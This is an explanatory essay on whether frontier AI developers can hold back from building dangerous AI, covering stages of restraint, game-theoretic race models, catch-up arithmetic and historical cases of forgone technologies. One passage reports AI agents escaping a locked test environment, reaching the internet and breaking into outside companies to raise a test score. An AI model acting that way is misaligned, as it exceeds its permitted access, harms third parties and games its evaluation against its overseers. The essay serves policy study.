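# Can an organisation refrain from building dangerous AI that it is able to build?

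## What it means to hold back a capability

Restraint is a decision not to build, use or release something despite being able to. Governments and scientists have practised it with weapons, drugs and genetics experiments, and many plans for making artificial intelligence safe now depend on it. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their newest models can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and the companies expect later models to take over much of AI research.

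Several of these companies have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes too dangerous to handle as usual. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the general form as an "if-then commitment". The developer names in advance a capability that could lead to catastrophe (a "tripwire"), and promises to have strong and perhaps costly protections in place if a model reaches it. If those protections do not exist yet, the developer has to wait for them, so the plan depends on the developer's ability to wait.

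Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, proposed a simple model of the problem in 2025. Every developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range and careful testing shows where its limit is, but if the frontier reaches that limit, the developer has to stop until research extends it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that moment is close. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no lab has solved the alignment of AI systems (getting them to act as their makers intend) and their monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

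In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith roughly calculates when delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile. About 0.75% of living people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people not yet born. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. His main doubt is that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, might grow during the delay. If he is even roughly right, what matters is whether an organisation can hold back for years, and holding back for a fortnight does not show that it can.

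### Four places to stop

A developer can hold back at any of four stages in creating a model, and what it gains by doing so differs a good deal between stages. First, researchers develop methods. The company then applies these methods in a training run, which uses a large amount of computing power and produces the model's weights, a file of numbers. Next, staff run the model inside the company to test it and to do work. Finally, the company may release it to the public.

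The best-known case of scientists declining to do the research at all comes from biology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes how early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and later adopted guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Nobody can steal or misuse a method that nobody has found, so a halt at this stage removes more danger than a halt at any later one. But it does not prevent discoveries by others, which are hard to monitor because, as Carlsmith points out, research on algorithms does not need the expensive and conspicuous facilities that large training runs need. Stopping at this stage also gives up the most, because much of the research that might make AI safe requires real AI systems.

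A developer can also do the research but not train the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. Without a training run, there are no new weights to steal and no new model that could misbehave. But the company still has the staff, chips and methods, and the methods keep improving, both there and elsewhere.

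Carlsmith calculates how that improvement affects a halt, using a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over three halvings, or just over two years, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A rival with a hundredth needs about four and a half years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, which would cut the two years to about fifteen months. Progress might slow in a general halt, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments, or it might speed up as AI systems do more of the research. Either way, a ban on large training runs that still allows research gets weaker every month unless somebody keeps tightening it.

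A developer can also restrict its own use of a model between training and sale, a period that outsiders rarely see. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by halting runs of its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let the work resume in stages under tighter controls. Restricting internal use prevents this sort of damage. If thorough, it also denies the developer the boost to its own research that a strong model gives. However, the weights remain on the company's machines, where a thief or a later management can get at them.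 The restriction can also hardly be complete, because a developer must run a model to know what it has built, and the OpenAI break-out happened during a test.

Withholding release is the most visible form of restraint and probably the one people most often have in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview announced in April that the company would not make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and withholding it from the public denied that skill to criminals who might have bought access.

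The decision to withhold Mythos Preview removed none of the risks of using it internally. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour came to light only in the monitored internal use that followed. The model also sped up Anthropic's own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, published in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. People who mainly fear a hacking tool in the hands of strangers have reason to welcome a decision like this, but it offers little comfort to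 those who fear a company racing towards systems it cannot control, since the withheld model may speed up the race.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, drew that conclusion and proposed reversing the usual arrangement. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everybody else would have access to it. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself. He objected that Anthropic says it worries about AI improving itself, yet had reserved for its own research the use most relevant to that worry. His proposal would leave criminals with the hacking tool, so it is no substitute for withholding release. But it shows that withholding a model from the public and refraining from using it internally are separate decisions.

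### Being able to build it and having it

Good evidence about restraint must come from organisations that could have built a system, stood to gain by it, and decided not to. A university department that cannot afford a training run is not showing self-control by going without one. Neglect is not restraint either. Grace mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 and that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, but nobody had decided against penicillin in the meantime. Machines that no one wants, such as Grace's imaginary device for spreading caviar on roads, also provide little evidence.

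Being able to build a dangerous system carries risks of its own, and they are worse once the system exists. A model's weights are a file, so a thief who copies them once has them for good, an insider with access can misuse them the same day, and managers who decided not to use the model can easily change their minds months later. A developer that could build the system within a few months but has not is in a safer position. There is nothing finished to copy, and going ahead would take money, computing power and the cooperation of many people for long enough that a board or a government might notice and object. But its secrets can still leak, its staff can still leave for a rival, and the temptation to finish the system grows as the remaining work shrinks.

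In April 2026 Anthropic had already built its system, whereas in August OpenAI was able to start its largest planned run but had not done so. A developer cannot always choose which of these positions it is in. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Astra was already in training and evaluation by then. To be sure of never possessing a dangerous system, a company has to stop before it has evidence of danger, which is much harder to justify to investors and staff than stopping afterwards.

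### Alone or together

The discussion so far concerns a single developer. For cases with several developers, Carlsmith distinguishes "individual" from "collective" restraint. Individual, or unilateral, restraint means that one actor holds back regardless of what the others do. Collective restraint means that several actors hold back under an agreement, a law or a common enforcer.

An actor can hold back on its own in two ways. It can use up a lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability, so a developer that is nine months ahead can give up to nine months to safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, which means slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. It might do this because it thinks the risk of going on is too high, or because it refuses to be the one that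 destroys humanity even if somebody else is going to. It might also hope to reduce the pressure to race a little, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. A company that has dropped out can still publish safety research for others to use.

Unilateral restraint is attractive because a cautious actor can do it without a treaty or a concentration of power in an enforcer. But a developer that uses its lead to slow down can do so only until others catch up, and if every developer races to gain such a lead, no one's will be long. Carlsmith estimates that several years of delay would be worth having, and a lead of a few months would provide only a small part of that. Dropping out has no such time limit, but the companies that remain continue to create the danger. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes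 much less", since it changes little besides who is in front. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The value of such a conditional offer depends partly on the incentives, which game theorists have modelled, and partly on who could check. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about checks within one country. A regulator that builds no AI can examine a company's safety case and decide whether it may proceed to the next stage, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft. He sees no neutral party that could do this between rival states. Inspectors would need to see the most valuable technical secrets of the country under review, and that country would assume that its rivals would soon have them. One way out is to put all frontier development into a single project under common control. But the body that decides whether to go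 ahead would then also hold the system. The question would become whether that body can refrain from using what it has, and it could not cite competition as a reason to proceed.

### Three answers

One view is that no organisation can hold back for long. Grace disputes a common belief that technology follows an inevitable path and that trying to avoid any part of it is futile. Few people in the industry make so broad a claim, but many think a company's efforts to hold back are futile. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios reported that they explicitly acknowledged that no individual lab is in a position to slow down alone. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed it, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments, too, to tolerate catastrophic risks. If this view is right, the long halts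 on record should be ones in which the organisation could not have built the technology or had little to gain from it.

Grace answers that many have already held back. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, much medical research and the genetic modification of humans. She finds the last example especially telling because countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and, as far as she knows, they never explicitly agreed not to. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She is less sure about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, since states may have held back because these weapons are not useful. The same doubt applies to many other historical examples.

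The remaining answer is that an organisation can refrain only if it is specially built or externally bound. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Grace that humanity impedes technologies all the time, but they look to governments to ban advanced AI research rather than to developers to restrain themselves (*Can a technology really be stopped?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Yudkowsky has separately listed conditions that a project would have to meet before anyone could trust it to stop. OpenAI also takes this side, at least in its public statements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes its position that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports its call for an international body able to slow frontier development.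 The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", who were pessimistic about single companies, likewise asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

People who agree on outside limits disagree about what keeps developers from stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares think the obstacle is that people do not understand the threat. If so, a developer that did understand it might stop on its own. The signatories blame competitive pressure. If they are right, understanding the threat is not enough. Over a thousand people have described the danger in public and kept working, which is some evidence for the signatories' view, although many of these people may think it is not yet time to stop.

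## Formal models of racing and stopping

### The completion conjecture

Some people who doubt that anyone can hold back for long believe that every possible technology will eventually be built. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a careful version of this belief, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow. Bostrom thinks funding decisions affect the order in which capabilities arrive but have little effect on which ones eventually do. Work in other fields keeps improving instruments and understanding, until a neglected technology takes very little effort to develop or somebody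 reaches the same capability by another route.

This leaves room for restraint. The conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of thirty years, and by Carlsmith's estimate in the previous section only several years are needed. It concerns what humanity as a whole obtains, so any particular company may decline to take part. It also covers only obtaining a capability, and Bostrom notes that nobody has to use one once it exists.

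Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A lasting refusal to build dangerous AI would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture to show that such a refusal must fail assumes the conclusion. Still, Bostrom's reasoning suggests that refusing gets harder over time, because progress in the rest of science keeps making the refused technology easier to build.

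### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed competition for the failure to slow down. How strongly competition constrains a developer depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and game theorists have two standard models of this.

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Informing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whichever animal he or she expects the other to hunt. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, which is bad for both players. The stag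 hunt has a good one and a bad one, and which one the hunters reach depends on whether they trust each other.

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If both go slowly, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise there is some kind of shared world.

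Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world you lead has a value of 1, and a shared world has a value of *m*. Against a slow rival, racing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9*m*, so going slowly is better if *m* is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Against a racing rival, going slowly gives you a 40% chance of surviving in a world you do not lead, which is worth at most 0.4. Winning the race is worth 0.5, so racing is better.

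The value you put on a world led by the rival decides which game you are in. Suppose you put it at 0.5, with a shared world halfway between that and your own leadership, at 0.75, and suppose two racing countries are equally likely to win. Your prospects are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **You race** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, and going slowly is the better choice if you think the rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. If you value the rival's world at only 0.2 and the shared world at 0.6, you need to be about 84% sure. If you value the rival's world below about 0.11, the shared world is no longer good enough to justify going slowly, and racing is better whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risks of extinction have not changed. Two governments could therefore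 agree on every technical fact about the danger and still be unable to hold back, because each regards the other's victory as nearly as bad as extinction.

In a stag hunt, expectations can be self-fulfilling. If a country says its rival is certain to race, and races for that reason, it gives the rival a reason to race too. Carlsmith concludes that credible signs of willingness to slow down are worth giving, though he does not claim that, without any enforcement, the incentives favour slowing down.

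The example leaves out a great deal. Its two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Both know the risks, and going slowly reliably reduces them. The example also assumes that the danger in a race comes only from whoever finishes first. Carlsmith points out that a second racer may add risk, since one country's safety work could fail where the other's succeeds. In the extreme case, both countries build the system, the two failures are independent, and either one is fatal. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With the values in the table, joining the race is then worth 0.15 and staying out is worth 0.20, so a country should hold back even if its rival is racing.

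A more troubling change to the model is to let one government deny the risk. A government that sees no danger of extinction values racing against a slow rival at 1 and a shared slowdown at 0.75, so it races. An agreement to slow down does not attract it either, because it values a race between the two at 0.75 if it expects to win half the time, and at more if it expects to win more often. The other government, which does see the danger, is now certain to face a rival that races. On the original numbers it should race too, so the good equilibrium disappears.

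Grace observes that agreement on the facts can make a treaty unnecessary. Almost nobody eats sand, because nearly everyone knows that it is against their interest. If developers were as sure that a certain kind of AI would destroy its makers, they would need little further coordination to avoid building it. Developers are nowhere near that sure, and one who put the probability at 50% might still take the gamble.

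### How much care the winner takes

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race, which Carlsmith's example leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

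A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* represents how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by dropping its precautions.

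The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen safety *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than letting another team win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

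If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop some precautions and overtake it. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If enmity is halved, the same lead supports a level of 0.6. This formalises the idea that a developer can use its lead to take more care, and it implies that a given lead allows more safety when rivals would not much mind the leader winning.

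Armstrong and colleagues also solve a case in which each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

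Adding teams increases the danger in every row of the table and usually elsewhere in the model. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and directing research towards methods where cutting corners brings less advantage.

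Their most surprising result is that knowing about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Ignorance of all capabilities is never worse than private or public knowledge, and when enmity is high, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge once skill matters enough. A leader takes more risks to stay ahead when it can see that a rival is close behind. AI companies are now fairly close to the public case, since anyone can compare their released models on the same tests. The danger of such knowledge complicates collective restraint, which requires rivals to check on one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. An ideal inspector would confirm that a company had stopped without revealing how far it had got, but in practice it is hard to learn one without the other.

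In this model, somebody always builds the AI. A team can choose how careful to be, but it cannot decline to build, and the teams cannot stop together. The model is therefore relevant to how much safety work a developer can do while staying in the race, but not to whether it could give up the project.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if nobody is trying to win a race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all care only about the common good. Any member can carry out a project alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, the group avoids it only if every member recognises this, so the outcome depends on the judgement of the most optimistic member.

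If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers, each 5% likely to misjudge a dangerous system as safe, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is 64%. To keep the total risk for ten developers down to 5%, each could be wrong only about once in 200 times. If all ten face a fresh decision in each of three years, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 79%.

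These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same tests and reasoned alike, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would fall towards 5%. Frontier developers hire from the same small field and read the same research, so the true chance is probably between 5% and the figure for independent errors. New entrants with different beliefs would raise it.

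Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which secrecy failed in this way. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to tell. Staff at the American magazine *Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did harm. They are surer that harm was done in 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many others could have done so but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

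They propose three remedies, each suited to different circumstances. The first is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous in itself.

An actor can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone, by asking what it would believe if everybody else had decided against the project. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only in that case. In one worked example, the typical error and the typical value of a project are both 1 unit. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54 units. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the curse in its full form afflicts only actors who skip this correction,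 and Bostrom and colleagues say much the same. But the correction works only for an actor that wants what is good for everyone. A company that would profit from being the only one to go ahead has no such reason to hold back when others do.

The remaining remedy is deference, in which each actor keeps its own opinion but lets a law, a custom or a majority vote decide what it does. Biologists did roughly this in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together. Where no vote is possible, an actor can predict how one would turn out and follow that result.

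Bostrom and colleagues note that such votes, if limited to those able to carry out the project, leave out everyone who thought it a bad idea and therefore never acquired the means. A poll of frontier developers on whether to build superintelligence would have this problem, because organisations that refused on principle would not be frontier developers.

Deference also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it, and many people are glad he did. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can veto a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will reject too many good projects. A body that needed unanimity to approve the next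 stage of AI development could stop easily but would struggle to start again.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer that stops needs to know how soon another will reach the same point, but none of these models includes calendar time. The catch-up times given earlier come from a short formula. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, a rival with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power catches up after *h* × log₂(*k*) months. A rival with a tenth as much takes about 27 months if the halving time is eight months, and about 15 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year, which means a halving every 4.6 months.

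Neither rate is known well. The eight-month estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so the same rival could need anywhere from 17 to 47 months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used results on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra computing power alone raises capability, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families, each trained with one recipe. They attributed the rest of the yearly improvement to better methods. The results differed so much between families that the estimate ranges from no gain to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, the rival would need seven months. The calculation also assumes that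 methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues could not test.

A rival is also unlikely to stay at a tenth of the leader's computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the rival expanded at that pace while the leader made no further progress, it would catch up in about ten months at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and about eight at the faster one.

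A frontier developer's nearest competitors, however, are slightly behind it and have roughly the same resources, not a tenth as much. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, which puts the whole group within about four months of each other. A company that stops alone therefore has perhaps four months before its competitors catch up. The longer figures apply if all the large developers stop together and only a much smaller one refuses. The difference between four months and two years is a fair measure of how much time collective restraint adds.

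Followers might also catch up more slowly during a broad pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, fewer people would work on making AI more capable, and the rewards for that work would be smaller. Followers would also lose whatever they had been learning from the leaders' newest models and publications. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if the pause reduces total work on capabilities, which a single company's pause would hardly do.

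By the same arithmetic, several countries that agreed to limit computing power would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the most capable permitted model at a constant level. After three years the limit would be about 1/23 of its original size if the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, and 1/216 if efficiency grows sixfold a year. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic systems for at least a few years. He worries that, because states cannot see into each other's research, each may suspect the other of secretly improving its algorithms and do the same itself. They would then be racing to improve algorithms even though they had stopped racing to increase computing power.

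### What waiting costs

The calculations above assume that waiting does no harm to those who wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die before long without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

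He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

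That figure is startling mainly because the choice is so crude. Bostrom finds that waiting is often worthwhile when the model allows it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ now (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400), and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at rate *r*. Waiting a little longer lowers that risk, but some people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where the two effects balance.

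Suppose the risk starts at 50% and halves every year. Under the formula, the best choice is to wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If it falls by a hundredth each year, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch at once. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety work reduces it at an intermediate speed.

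In a more elaborate version, safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have a system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan relies entirely on the hardest kind of restraint, because the developer would have to leave a finished system largely unused while people it might save were dying and rivals were a few months behind.

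Bostrom counts only the interests of people now living, leaves future generations for later work, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Carlsmith first replies that ignoring future people when the whole future is at stake seems a glaring moral omission. He also thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high, and he doubts that the model captures what living people want, since hardly anyone organises their life around surviving until superintelligence arrives.

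Counting future people makes the recommended wait much longer. The relevant danger during the wait is then that some other catastrophe ends civilisation, and Carlsmith puts the chance of that at 0.1% a year. If that figure replaces the death rate, and a safe superintelligence is assumed to remove the danger entirely, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of 8.4 years instead of 3.9 if the risk from AI halves every year, and about 38 years instead of 9.4 if it falls by a tenth every year. Carlsmith does not argue for waits that long, because he expects the easiest safety gains to come early. But he and Bostrom both conclude that a delay of some years can be worthwhile when the initial risk is substantial.

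Their disagreement also matters for who makes the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay by D. Binder (2021), weighed the same trade-off for humanity as a whole and found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept. It added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Bostrom's model likewise implies that old or ill people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people. A chief executive who hopes to live for centuries could therefore believe the danger is real and still stop later than the public would want.

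### Models and real organisations

Formal models can expose hidden premises. The claim that a rational developer must race assumes, beyond danger and competition, that rivals will race anyway or that losing to them would be nearly as bad as extinction. The models also show which changes, such as less enmity or fewer independent decision-makers, would help under stated conditions.

These models do not provide values for their inputs. Carlsmith invented his figures of 50, 60 and 10% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues list other simplifications in their model: every team feels the same enmity towards every other, knowledge of capabilities is either perfect or absent, and teams go straight to the equilibrium rather than reaching it by trial and error. Researchers can test some of these assumptions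 by watching people play simulated races.

Each player in these models is a single mind that carries out whatever it decides, which is a deeper limitation for the question of restraint. A company has investors who have paid for growth, managers whose standing depends on the next AI model, and researchers who can leave for a competitor. Its safety staff may put the risk at 50% while its sales staff put it at zero. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, he remarks that their value depends on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results affect what they do, but in the equations they always are. A real developer could be in a stag hunt, trust its rivals, calculate correctly that it should stop, and still fail to do so.

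## Technologies that were delayed or never pursued

### Three resisted temptations

People have sometimes turned down a technology that looked very valuable, and their reasons can be used to check the formal models' predictions. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts a case only if somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that abandons a process because it might blow up the company's own factory would not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, then answer a standard set of questions about each, including how much value people gave up and why.

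Jeffrey Heninger has completed three studies for the project. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises them:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Since | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 | Local opposition grew into national movements |
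| Human challenge trials of vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 alone | 1974 | Ethics boards had little reason to approve them |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. The countries that stand to gain most say that nobody has studied its feasibility and safety enough, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented those studies. Italy banned nuclear power outright, while safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines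 forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after several vaccines had been approved in the usual way.

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. For nuclear power, AI Impacts elsewhere puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries. It also looks only for cases in which people held back, so its project can show that this happens, and how, but not how often people give in to the temptation.

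### What kept people from going ahead

AI Impacts gives most weight to social norms, particularly when they support an enforced rule. If Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with covid, losing its standing in medicine would have hurt it more than a fine, and it might not have survived as a company. Norms are weaker against people who can act in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons research. They also vary from place to place. Building a nuclear plant, for example, is far more acceptable in France than in Italy.

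When a technology is new, a few scientists can have great influence, because politicians and the public defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. Only a minority of climate scientists support research on geoengineering, and small advocacy groups have stopped experiments. But a small group's taboo is also easy to break because, as with the unilateralist's curse, one respected dissenter is enough. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

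People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit when it goes well and rarely hold them to account for what they fail to approve. Grace gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. That is a terrible record for a vaccine regulator, but the same bias against approval could be just what is needed for a technology that might kill everyone. AI Impacts suggests considering something like medical ethics boards for AI safety.

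Blocking the use of a technology can also slow its development. The cost of nuclear plants at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led engineers to build fewer plants and try fewer new designs, so they learned less about making plants cheap and safe. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build plants. Geoengineering is in a similar loop. Critics oppose experiments because nobody has shown that it is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. These two cases suggest that refusals can also get easier over time, because a neglected technology remains unattractive, whereas Bostrom's reasoning implies that they get harder.

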